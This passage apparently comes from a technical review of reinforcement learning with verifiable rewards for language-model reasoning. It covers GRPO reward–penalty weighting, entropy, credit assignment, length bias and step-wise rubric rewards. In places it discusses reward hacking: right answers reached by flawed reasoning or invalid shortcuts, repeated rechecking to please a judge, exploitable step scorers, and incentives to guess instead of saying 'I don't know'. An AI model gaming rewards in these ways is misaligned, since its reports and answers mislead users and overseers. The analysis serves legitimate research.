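Yu and colleagues made the same tenfold change to GRPO, with ordinary GRPO as the control. They also trained on MATH with eight rollouts per problem. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dividing the advantages of correct rollouts by 10 gave better pass@k than GRPO on all three benchmarks and kept pass@256 level with the untrained model. Multiplying them by 10 did not improve on GRPO, made entropy fall fastest, and did worst on MATH and AIME 2025 beyond 16 attempts. When they raised entropy by a similar amount without changing the balance between correct and incorrect rollouts, performance fell and the outputs became repetitive, so higher entropy alone doesn't explain the gain.

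This experiment changes more than the balance between reward and penalty. With λ applied to GRPO's advantages, the expected update on a problem becomes

$$\frac{\lambda(1-p)+p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla p$$

At λ = 0.1, a problem with one correct rollout in eight receives 21% of its usual update, while a problem with seven correct receives 89%, so the change also makes training favour easy problems. Weighted-REINFORCE does not favour them, because its expected update is 1.1∇p at every solve rate. It preserved pass@256 too, which suggests that the smaller weight on rewards matters more than the shift towards easy problems.

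Yu and colleagues warn that training with such small rewards can later become unstable, when wrong solutions that the model is overconfident about displace correct ones. This resembles the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw after hundreds of steps of negative-only training. Keeping a tenth of the reward was enough to prevent that decline in Zhu and colleagues' recipe, which had no baseline, but Yu and colleagues did not find it reliably safe with GRPO.

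### Milder ratios

Tang and colleagues tested weightings between these extremes. Using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they multiplied the advantages of either correct or wrong rollouts by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and left the other unchanged. Heavier rewards made the training score rise faster, but entropy fell and responses got shorter. Heavier penalties kept entropy higher and responses longer, but slowed progress on the training problems. A reward-to-penalty ratio of 0.5 gave the best validation results.

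They also found that the ratio of reward to penalty mattered more than their absolute weights. For example, doubling the reward gave similar training curves to halving the penalty. This is expected with the Adam optimiser, because the two settings differ only by an overall factor of 2.

In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar sweep on medical questions with free-form answers. Such answers have no checker, so they counted a response as positive if it scored at least the group's mean on a mixture of measures. They trained Qwen3-8B with either the reward or the penalty weighted from 0.05 to 5 and the other fixed at 1. A reward-to-penalty ratio of 0.2 worked best, whether they reached it by lowering the reward or raising the penalty.

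That agreement supports Tang and colleagues' point about ratios, but the sweep's results are too erratic to identify the best ratio precisely. On a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, a ratio of 0.2 scored 0.337, 0.1 scored 0.322 and 0.05 scored 0.263, while removing the reward scored 0.327. Some of these differences are probably noise, since there is no obvious reason for a tiny reward to do worse than both a small one and none.

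### Two ways to unbalance training

Decugis and colleagues studied the balance between rewards and penalties with their AsymGRPO method. It subtracts the group mean, as Dr. GRPO does, and divides the penalty on wrong rollouts by a constant δ, so δ = 0.5 doubles the penalties and values above 1 shrink them. (The caption of their Figure 3 reverses this definition by attributing excessive reward to δ < 1.) They trained on 25,000 competitive programming problems and tested on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and on AIME. The reinforcement learning included no maths competition problems, but they had already fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions in both programming and maths.

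When rewards dominate, entropy collapses. Decugis and colleagues argue that correct solutions resemble one another, so reinforcing them concentrates the model on a narrow set. They support this with an approximate formula for the change in entropy H during one update with learning rate η:

$$\Delta H \approx \eta\,\big[(m_S - m_F)\,H - \text{Cov}(A, \log \pi)\big]$$

Here m_S and m_F are the positive and negative gradient masses, and the covariance measures whether more likely outputs get higher advantages. The first term, presented as the effect of imbalance, has the wrong sign for the paper's argument because it is positive when rewards dominate, which predicts rising entropy. The formula also predicts a change in entropy when every rollout has the same advantage, even though the average update would then be zero. The evidence for this failure mode therefore comes from the measured entropy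 curves, which agree with those of the other studies.

Heavy penalties led to a different failure, in the network's weights. Decugis and colleagues subtracted the starting weights from the trained ones and examined the change in the output layer, the matrix that converts the network's internal state into logits. They used singular value decomposition, which splits the change into directions and gives the size of each. In 7-billion-parameter models trained with heavier penalties, a single direction held 78–96% of the change, measured by squared size, compared with 61–62% when rewards and penalties were weighted equally. The output layer also accounted for about 90% of the change to the whole model under heavier penalties, compared with less than 10% under equal weighting.

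That one direction mostly lowered the scores of tokens that don't belong in code, such as Chinese, Russian and Thai text. A model can learn this quickly and benefit, but further updates in the same direction teach it little else. Decugis and colleagues tested how much these models relied on the change by periodically moving the last four layers back towards their starting values. This erased most of the gains from δ = 0.5 but helped a model trained with equal weights for rewards and penalties.

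Their explanation is that solutions fail in many different ways, so the specific corrections from wrong rollouts tend to cancel and leave only what the failures share. In support of this, once the researchers had removed the shared direction, internal states from correct rollouts were 2.4 to 4.4 times as similar to one another as those from wrong rollouts. But another of their checks is evidence against it. They averaged the remaining gradient contributions over 54,700 tokens from wrong rollouts and 8,968 from correct ones. The difference in sample size alone would make the average for wrong rollouts 0.40 times as large as the average for correct ones. Extra cancellation among failures should make that ratio even lower, but they measured 0.73 to 0.79.

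It is unclear whether maths training has the same problem. A programming task gives the model an easy lesson in avoiding non-code tokens, and a maths-trained model may have no equivalent. The damage to test scores was also modest. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Pass@1, equal weights | Pass@1, δ = 0.5 | Pass@100, equal weights | Pass@100, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
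| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4% | 35.7% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 37.9% | 43.1% | 81.4% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6% | 26.6% | 68.3% | 66.0% |

In Decugis and colleagues' experiments, heavier penalties raised pass@1 on AIME but lowered pass@100 by about 2 points, so their claim that heavier penalties reduce generalisation to AIME holds only for pass@100. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in the maths runs by Zhu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, where favouring penalties helped most at large k.

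### The other AsymGRPO

Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, also call their method AsymGRPO, but it works differently. Where Decugis and colleagues multiply every penalty by the same constant, Gu and colleagues let the weights vary with the group's solve rate p:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\beta_+} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta_-}$$

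This weighting is the ±1 reward with no baseline when the exponents β₊ and β₋ are both 0, and GRPO when both are 0.5. A larger β₊ gives more reward to rare successes on hard problems, and a larger β₋ moves the penalty towards occasional failures on easy ones.

To separate the two effects, the researchers changed one exponent at a time from 0 to 0.5 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. They call the runs Pos-Only and Neg-Only, though both still train on correct and wrong rollouts. Both runs were more accurate than those with the plain ±1 reward, although Pos-Only ended with higher entropy and Neg-Only with lower. Adding a general entropy bonus also raised entropy, but gave lower accuracy than Pos-Only.

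From this, Gu and colleagues argue that there are two kinds of entropy: "productive" entropy, which keeps alternative correct solutions available, and "noisy" entropy, which comes from failed rollouts and should be reduced. They point out that wrong solutions often share long opening passages with correct ones, so penalising wrong solutions also makes correct ones less likely. As β₋ rose from 0 to 0.5, each update increased the probability of correct rollouts more. At 0.75 this benefit disappeared, which they attribute to penalties on common failures becoming too weak.

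The algebra suggests a simpler explanation for the difference between the two runs. Dividing Pos-Only's weights by Neg-Only's gives √((1−p)/p) for both correct and wrong rollouts, where p is the solve rate. At any given solve rate, the two runs therefore balance reward against penalty identically and differ only in how much each problem counts. Pos-Only favours hard problems, while Neg-Only favours easy ones. Taken as written, the formulas also make Pos-Only penalise all-wrong groups and ignore all-correct ones, while Neg-Only ignores all-wrong groups and rewards all-correct ones.

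Extra reward on problems the model already solves should lower entropy, and penalties on wrong answers it is likely to give should raise it. The opposite entropy curves therefore do not prove that entropy from failed rollouts is harmful. When Gu and colleagues reversed how either weight depends on the solve rate, the benefit disappeared, which fits this reading.

The conflict with Decugis and colleagues is also smaller than the wording suggests. On problems the model solves less than half the time, Neg-Only penalises wrong rollouts less than the ±1 reward does, so the resulting fall in entropy is consistent with the claim that penalties help sustain entropy. The disagreement is over whether that fall is desirable. Gu and colleagues report that their full method, which tunes the two exponents separately, beat strong baselines on five maths benchmarks and helped several base models.

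### Changing the balance during training

If weighting rewards lightly keeps solutions varied but eventually destabilises training, a fixed ratio of rewards to penalties is a compromise between variety and stability. Four of these groups therefore adjust the ratio during training.

| Method | What controls the change | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-GRAE (Yu and colleagues) | Average solve rate | Lighter rewards, easier problems | Equal weights, harder problems |
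| A3PO (Tang and colleagues) | Training step | Extra weight on tokens that raise entropy | Ordinary weights |
| EAPO (Zeng and colleagues) | Entropy relative to its starting value | Base reward weight | Lighter rewards if entropy falls |
| FADE (Decugis and colleagues) | Entropy and average solve rate | Equal weights, harder problems | Heavier penalties if entropy falls, medium problems |

A-GRAE multiplies the advantage of each correct rollout by min(1, ω/α), where ω is the mean 0/1 reward in the batch and α is a threshold. If α were 0.5 and 20% of rollouts were correct, those rollouts would keep 40% of their usual advantage. The formula depends on wrong answers scoring 0, because with ±1 scores ω would be negative whenever the model failed more than half the time, and training would push the model away from correct answers.

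On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding A-GRAE to GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH from 76.5% to 78.3% and pass@256 from 95.0% to 96.5%. On AIME 2025, pass@1 rose from 10.3% to 11.3%, and pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 56.7%, a gain of three problems. When Yu and colleagues tested A-GRAE's two parts separately, giving the reward less weight mainly improved pass@k, while shifting emphasis between easy and hard problems mainly improved pass@1.

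Averaged over nine values of k, GRPO with A-GRAE scored slightly higher than the much simpler Weighted-REINFORCE on MATH (90.8% against 90.1%) and slightly lower on AIME 2025 (30.9% against 31.1%). Yu and colleagues report 27 figures for Weighted-REINFORCE, and 25 of them match those Zhu and colleagues published, so they should not count as an independent replication.

A3PO initially gives extra weight to individual tokens that are unlikely in correct rollouts or likely in wrong ones, the two groups whose updates raise entropy. It then steadily reduces the extra weight to zero. Tang and colleagues found that keeping it for too long widened the mismatch between the rollout and training software and made performance collapse.

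FADE runs in nearly the opposite order to A-GRAE. It starts by weighting rewards and penalties equally and focusing on hard problems. This focus fades as the average solve rate rises, and ends when the rate reaches 60%. FADE increases the penalties once entropy drops below a target. Decugis and colleagues delay this increase because they want the model's weights to change in many directions first. EAPO also favours penalties when entropy falls, but Zeng and colleagues describe this as preserving exploration, while Decugis and colleagues describe it as beginning exploitation.

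At 7 billion parameters, FADE raised pass@1 on LiveCodeBench v6 from GRPO's 37.4% to 40.7%, and pass@100 from 62.5% to 68.2%. Pass@1 also rose from 37.9% to 44.5% on AIME 2024 and from 24.6% to 28.6% on AIME 2025, though pass@100 on AIME 2025 stayed at 68.3%. Decugis and colleagues also report that FADE's pass@1 peaked 20,000 steps earlier than that of the best fixed rule, which gives rewards and penalties equal weight. But on LiveCodeBench v5, another of their fixed rules, with unequal weights, reached 56.1% pass@1 in 20,000 steps, while FADE took 30,000 to reach the same score.

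No study has compared the two orders using the same training recipe. "Early" may also refer to different stages in different papers, since Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps and Decugis and colleagues trained some of their 7-billion-parameter models for 50,000. Batch sizes and step sizes vary too, so the timing in one paper is not a reliable guide to the timing in another.

### How far the recommendations agree

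In the studies that varied the balance directly, making rewards much heavier than penalties lowered entropy and reduced variety. These studies also support keeping some reward for correct answers, usually for stability, but they differ on how much. The best or recommended reward-to-penalty ratios range from 0.5 in Tang and colleagues' sweep to 0.1 in Weighted-REINFORCE, which has no baseline and so tilts even more strongly towards penalties on hard problems. Penalties rely on the model already having a good alternative to switch to, so the best ratio probably depends on the starting model, and most of the models tested come from the Qwen family.

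Decugis and colleagues tested unequal weighting on a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, again trained on programming. Besides FADE, they tried a fixed rule that weights correct rollouts by (1 − p)² and wrong ones by p². This rule favours rewards on hard problems and penalties on easy ones, much as Gu and colleagues recommend.

| Rule | LiveCodeBench v6, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@100 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@100 |
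|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 62.0% | 58.4% | 94.9% | 46.1% | 80.0% |
| Equal weights, hard problems favoured | 61.2% | 41.2% | 91.7% | 27.4% | 84.6% |
| (1 − p)² and p² | 62.8% | 70.3% | 93.3% | 58.7% | 83.3% |
| FADE | 63.1% | 64.6% | 93.3% | 52.7% | 83.1% |

The fixed unequal rule beat equal weights by about 12 points at pass@1 on both AIME tests, and FADE by about 6. But AIME scores varied widely among models that were almost equally good at programming. Favouring hard problems while keeping rewards and penalties equal lowered scores by 17 to 19 points. Decugis and colleagues estimate their margins of error by resampling answers, which doesn't capture differences between training runs. These gaps could therefore partly reflect luck in how well programming skills carried over to maths.

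The table also has no results for a constant ratio like those used by Zhu, Tang, Yu and their colleagues. Decugis and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model with penalties 25% heavier than rewards (δ = 0.8), but they used it to study the model's parameters and published no pass@k scores. A single direction accounted for 46% of the change in its output layer, compared with 2% when rewards and penalties had equal weight. They conclude that the collapse weakens with scale, but the imbalance was also milder in this run than in the smaller models' runs, which used δ = 0.3 or 0.5.

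## One score for a whole solution: flawed reasoning, sound steps and length

Changing the balance between rewards and penalties changes how strongly training pushes the probability of each rollout up or down, but training still pushes every token in a rollout in the same direction. Working out which parts of a solution deserve the score is called credit assignment.

More precise credit would score each step separately. The table uses the earlier failed attempt at DAPO's circle problem, in which only the final addition was wrong. The solve rate is again 0.25, and the later chances of success are invented for illustration.

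| Step | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Change | GRPO's weight before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the square | 0.45 | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Finds the smallest x | 0.85 | +0.40 | −0.25 |
| Adds wrongly | 0 | −0.85 | −0.25 |

The changes add up to −0.25, which is the rollout's 0/1 score minus the solve rate. GRPO applies that total to every step, including the two that helped.

With fresh rollouts, both ways of assigning credit give the same update on average. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, sets out the standard derivation. The average result of whatever follows a step is the chance of success at that point. Subtracting the chance of success before the step doesn't change the average update, because that chance doesn't depend on which step the model takes next.

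### How often the score and the steps disagree

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured the disagreement on 1,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote in non-thinking mode to problems from DAPO's training set. They split each solution into steps and judged each step separately. Their published counts cover 997 of them.

| Final answer | Steps | Solutions | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
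|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All correct | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right | At least one wrong | 194 | 566 | 350 |
| Wrong | All correct | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | 591 | 1,521 | 1,630 |

In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong (350 of 1,928). In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct (1,622 of 3,252). Exactly half of the solutions that would earn +1 contained at least one mistake.

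The score therefore has the wrong sign for 38% of all steps, but training can still work because correct steps score higher on average than wrong ones. Under the ±1 reward, the average correct step scores −0.01 and the average wrong step −0.65. After subtracting the average over all steps, these become +0.24 and −0.39. This gap probably overstates how well the reward separates correct steps from wrong ones in GRPO, which only compares solutions to the same problem. The averages mix easy and hard problems, and hard problems produce both more wrong steps and more wrong answers.

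A correct step can also deserve a penalty if it lowers the chance of success, as when a true algebraic identity leads the model into a dead end. So training should not necessarily have rewarded every step counted in the 49.9%.

The step judgements also contain errors. Eighteen solutions ended in a wrong answer even though every step was judged correct, which should not normally happen. Either the judge missed a mistake or something went wrong with the final answer, such as its format.

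### The case that rewarding answers improves reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that an answer-only reward favours sound reasoning without ever checking it. Call a chain of reasoning correct if it is logically accurate and complete, and let p_c be the share of the model's solutions with correct reasoning. Let α be the probability that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same probability for incorrect reasoning. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

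$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{incorrect reasoning: } -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so an update makes correct reasoning more likely. Wen and colleagues use the 0/1 reward, but the ±1 reward gives the same result under GRPO.

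Xie and colleagues' counts give rough values for α and β. Of the 212 solutions with no wrong step, 194 had the right answer, so α is about 0.92. Of the other 785, 194 also had the right answer, so β is about 0.25. If the whole sample were treated as one large group, solutions with sound reasoning would get an average advantage of +1.08 and flawed ones −0.29.

However, the theorem is about averages, and a flawed solution that reaches the right answer still gets the full reward. It therefore does not follow that p_c rises monotonically, as Wen and colleagues conclude. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound and succeed 90% of the time, 10% use an invalid shortcut that always gives the right answer, and 70% are flawed and always fail. Then α is 0.9 and β is 0.125, so the assumption holds and sound reasoning becomes more common at first. But the shortcut succeeds more often than the sound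 method, so if the model had a separate adjustable score for each kind of solution, exact gradient training would eventually leave only the shortcut. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but here it would rise towards 1.

Their experiment addresses the dispute over pass@k results, in which the base model catches up with the trained one after enough attempts. They suspect that many of the base model's late successes are right answers reached by flawed reasoning. This is plausible for AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

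They therefore propose CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of the K solutions has both a right answer and correct reasoning. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability manually. The 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO scored higher on CoT-Pass@K than its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, at every K they tested, up to 1,024. When they repeated DAPO-style training, correct reasoning increased from the earliest stages, including on questions outside the training set.

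This is good evidence that DAPO's training improved more than the final answers. It is weaker evidence of how much the reasoning improved, because the judge requires working to be complete as well as accurate. A base model's solution that skips obvious steps would fail even if its method were sound, and a judge trained on R1's long solutions may be especially strict about this. The main comparison also covers only one pair of models.

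### Right answers that do not depend on the reasoning

A chain of reasoning can look correct without influencing the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after each token in turn and forces the model to answer at once. Let p_k be the probability of the model's original answer when it has only the first k of its T reasoning tokens. Then

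$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. A CIR near zero means that cutting the reasoning short hardly changes the answer.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. A low SR suggests that the reasoning is too vague to determine the answer by itself, but a high SR doesn't show that the reasoning is right, since GPT-4o mini could make the same mistake both times.

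The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles and exercises, many of them not mathematical. Training improved accuracy overall, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. After training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On an advanced geometry task, for example, the model learned to write out slopes and line equations that led to the answer. On a matrix manipulation task, it became more accurate but came to write only a vague plan as its working.

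A weakness in CIR could explain some of the low scores. If a model finds the answer in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it, most of the cuts come too late to change the answer, so CIR is at most a tenth of its maximum even though the reasoning was essential. This is unlikely to explain most of the results. When the researchers trained the same model to answer directly, without any reasoning, it did about as well as the model that reasoned first, or better, on the tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15.

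These findings are compatible with Wen and colleagues' theorem. If the model's answer is effectively fixed before it starts to reason, correct and incorrect reasoning lead to the right answer equally often. Then α equals β, both average advantages are zero, and the reward has no systematic effect on the quality of the reasoning. A small model can solve some ReasoningGym tasks this way. A 32-billion-parameter model is much less likely to get a hard competition problem right without working through it, so the reward can select for better reasoning on such problems. An answer-only reward should therefore improve reasoning most on problems that the model cannot solve without reasoning.

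Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also found that a small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before reinforcement learning raised both CIR and SR, which then continued to improve. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, with no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary RLVR.

### Why long wrong answers can get off lightly

GRPO's original loss divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so an advantage of −1 counts one eighth as much per token in an 8,000-token rollout as in a 1,000-token one.

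Dividing by a solution's length creates what Liu and colleagues call a response-level length bias. Training penalises each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, which favours longer wrong answers. It also reinforces each token more in a short correct answer than in a long one, which favours shorter correct answers. The true policy gradient doesn't divide by length, because a solution's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, not their average.

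Liu and colleagues found the same bias as in GRPO in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including those behind SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Each implementation divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. The researchers suspect that programmers carried this over from pre-training, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it is harmless.

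Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the rollout's length, and no longer divides by the standard deviation of the scores. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group. The table compares both with GRPO on a group of four rollouts, two correct ones of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and two wrong ones of 1,000 and 8,000. With ±1 scores, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so all three rules give the wrong rollouts an advantage of −1.

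| Loss | Divisor for each token | Penalty per token, 1,000-token answer | Penalty per token, 8,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Rollout's length × 4 | 1/4,000 | 1/32,000 |
| DAPO | Tokens in the group | 1/12,000 | 1/12,000 |
| Dr. GRPO | 20,480 × 4 | 1/81,920 | 1/81,920 |

Dr. GRPO's smaller token weights only make the update smaller, which a higher learning rate can offset. Within a group, neither Dr. GRPO nor DAPO gives a token less weight because its answer is long. DAPO still has a milder version of the problem between groups, since a token counts for less when the other answers in its group are long.

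Both corrections also remove GRPO's equal balance between rewards and penalties. In this example, 9,000 tokens get a penalty and 3,000 get a reward, so penalties have three times the total weight. Long wrong answers therefore shift training towards penalties, even when nobody has chosen unequal weights.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with a 0/1 reward. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter and kept accuracy about the same. A Llama model with extra mathematical pre-training showed the same difference in length. Because Dr. GRPO changes both divisions at once, we can't tell from these runs how much of the effect comes from the length term alone.

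This result is a reason not to treat longer output as a sign of better reasoning, as many people did with R1-Zero. Some of the growth may come from the division by length. Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than its base model did, but that more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. Length can also grow for other reasons, as it did in Tang and colleagues' negative-only runs.

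The DAPO team also objected to averaging the loss within each rollout, as GRPO does. This penalised the gibberish and repetition that often appeared in very long rollouts too weakly, and entropy and length rose unhealthily. Switching to a token-level loss raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41% to 42%, but the team kept it because it made training more stable and length grow more steadily.

### Answers that run out of space

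The plain ±1 rule gives −1 to a solution cut off at the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound and only needed another hundred tokens. *DAPO* treats this as noise in the reward. Excluding truncated rollouts from the loss made training more stable and raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%, the largest gain from any of the paper's changes except dynamic sampling.

They later added a gradual penalty, which raised the score from 38% to 41%. For a solution of length |y|, the penalty added to the correctness score is

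$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens thus scores 0.5 instead of 1. Each gain reported here may depend on the changes the team had already made.

A length penalty can have a much larger effect than its size suggests if the trainer keeps groups in which every answer is right. Suppose sixteen rollouts are all correct, but one is slightly too long and scores 0.99 while the rest score 1. Dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation gives the long rollout an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it had scored 0.5. DAPO avoids this because its dynamic sampling discards groups whose answers are all correct, even if their total scores differ. A recipe that adds a length penalty to GRPO without such a filter would penalise some correct answers more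 heavily than most wrong ones.

### Scoring each step with a rubric

A trainer can add information to the reward. Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), for example, gives a language-model judge a checklist for each problem. But it combines the results into a single number, so good and bad steps in the same solution still get the same weight.

Xie and colleagues propose Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), which attaches each checklist item to a particular step. Some items reward standard good practice, some penalise known mistakes, and some give a bonus for things like checking the answer by a second method. To write the checklists, GPT-5 attempted about 16,000 problems several times each, then compared its correct and flawed attempts.

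During training, the judge marks each rollout and adds up the points for each step. The trainer compares each step's total with the totals for the same-numbered step in the other rollouts for that problem, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does for whole solutions. A token's advantage is the ordinary GRPO advantage plus the normalised score for its step.

On six maths benchmarks, SRaR beat RaR, the strongest of the other methods, by an average of 3.57 points on Qwen3-8B and 2.75 on Qwen3-32B, both in non-thinking mode. On AIME 2025, the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. Under RaR, Qwen3-8B learned to rewrite and recheck its work repeatedly, often without finishing, because visible checking was rewarded. It did this in 48.1% of its AIME 2025 solutions, compared with 26.5% under SRaR.

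Xie and colleagues argue that SRaR removes the incentive for such looping because rubric scores never enter the baseline for the final answer. But the formula still adds the rubric term to the token's advantage, so a step that the judge scores highly gets a higher weight. With sixteen rollouts, the term can reach 3.87 in either direction, enough to outweigh the score for the final answer. The remaining 26.5% suggests that some incentive to loop survived.

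Matching steps by number is also crude. In step 3, one rollout may be completing the square while another is already checking its answer, but the method compares these steps as if they were attempts at the same thing. Even so, training collapsed when the researchers removed this normalisation, so some comparison between rollouts seems necessary.

They also report that every right answer SRaR produced on AIME 2025 had entirely correct reasoning, whereas half of the right answers in their original audit were reached through flawed reasoning. Human mathematicians should check this result, because training rewarded the model for writing steps that a language-model judge approves of. Models that score individual steps can also be exploited.

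### Partial credit that rewards presentation

The clearest evidence for keeping a simple right-or-wrong reward comes from physics. Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and diagrams, using either a 0/1 reward or a dense reward, which gives partial credit. The dense reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.10 for putting an answer in a box, 0.15 for recognisable units and 0.20 for a well-formed fraction. It deducts 0.25 for violating a conservation law and caps the total at 1.

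The table shows accuracy on four sets of open-ended physics problems, with a language model as the judge.

| Benchmark | Untrained | 0/1 reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |

The comparison uses one training run for each reward. Two more runs with the 0/1 reward give a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. Across the three 0/1 runs, the standard deviation was 6.4 points on PhysReason, 1.5 on OlympiadBench-Physics and 1.7 on PhysOlym-A. The gaps between the rewards on OlympiadBench-Physics (4.9 points) and PhysOlym-A (6.4 points) are therefore more convincing than the larger gap on PhysReason.

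The cap explains much of what went wrong. A correct answer already earns the full point, so presentation cannot raise its score, and nearly all of the partial credit goes to ranking wrong answers against each other. In 87% of the rollout pairs whose ranking the dense reward changed, both answers were wrong.

*Physics-R1* illustrates this with eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. Four are correct. The table shows the other four.

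| Wrong attempt | Dense score | GRPO advantage, dense | GRPO advantage, 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far off, with units and a fraction | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1 |
| Far off, with a fraction but no units | 0.30 | −0.83 | −1 |
| 19.8, with units but no fraction | 0.25 | −0.96 | −1 |
| No final answer | 0 | −1.59 | −1 |

The paper reports slightly different dense advantages, which do not match its scores. The attempt that misses by 1% gets more than twice the penalty of one that is far off but better presented. The four correct attempts get +0.96 each, down from +1, so the dense reward also reinforces correct answers slightly less.

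One of the paper's theoretical arguments for the 0/1 reward fails. The argument is that a right-or-wrong score gives the advantages the greatest possible variance, which is 1, but dividing by the standard deviation gives them that variance under any reward, including the dense one. The experiment is evidence against giving marks for presentation, but it doesn't show whether marks for correct physics would help. LENS, for instance, grades wrong answers without considering their format.

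### Credit for the working only when the answer is right

A third design rewards the reasoning, but only if the final answer is right. Zhu, Liu and colleagues used it in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) for logic puzzles about who owns an object or how people are related. Their reward is 1 if both the answer and the full reasoning trace match the reference, 0.2 if only the answer matches, and 0 if the answer is wrong.

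Under GRPO, this reward can penalise correct answers with faulty reasoning, which an answer-only reward would have reinforced. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two get both the reasoning and the answer right, two get only the answer right, and four get the answer wrong. The mean score is 0.3, and the advantages are +1.70, −0.24 and −0.73 respectively. If no rollout in the group is fully correct, those with only the right answer score highest and get the same positive advantage as they would under an answer-only reward.

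The rule gives no credit for sound steps in failed solutions. A solution with nine correct steps and one mistake scores 0 if the mistake makes the final answer wrong, the same as a solution with no correct steps. The researchers used a sweep over different proportions to help choose the 0.8 and 0.2 weights, then kept them fixed in their main experiments. They did not test partial credit for traces, or credit for good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. The main model had only 107 million parameters and each setting had a single training run, so the results are weak evidence about the best proportions for a large model.

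The design is also hard to transfer to mathematics. A program generates the puzzles and has a record of every event in the story, so it can supply a complete reference trace and compare the model's reasoning with it exactly. A competition problem usually has several valid solutions, and a trace that differs from the reference may be just as good. Checking that trace would require a judge that can follow an unfamiliar argument, and the right-or-wrong reward was meant to avoid the need for such a judge.

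## Guessing, confidence and saying "I don't know"

The ±1 reward gives a model no incentive to admit that it couldn't solve a competition problem. "I don't know" doesn't match the reference answer, so it scores −1, the same as a wrong number. A guess that is right with probability p scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is above −1 whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at an AIME answer, with one chance in a thousand of being right, averages −0.998.

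The 0/1 reward also encourages guessing, and so does a much larger penalty. If a wrong answer scores −100, "I don't know" also scores −100, so guessing still has the higher expected score. The heavier penalties covered earlier can keep a model's solutions varied, but no penalty deters guessing unless "I don't know" is scored differently from a wrong answer.

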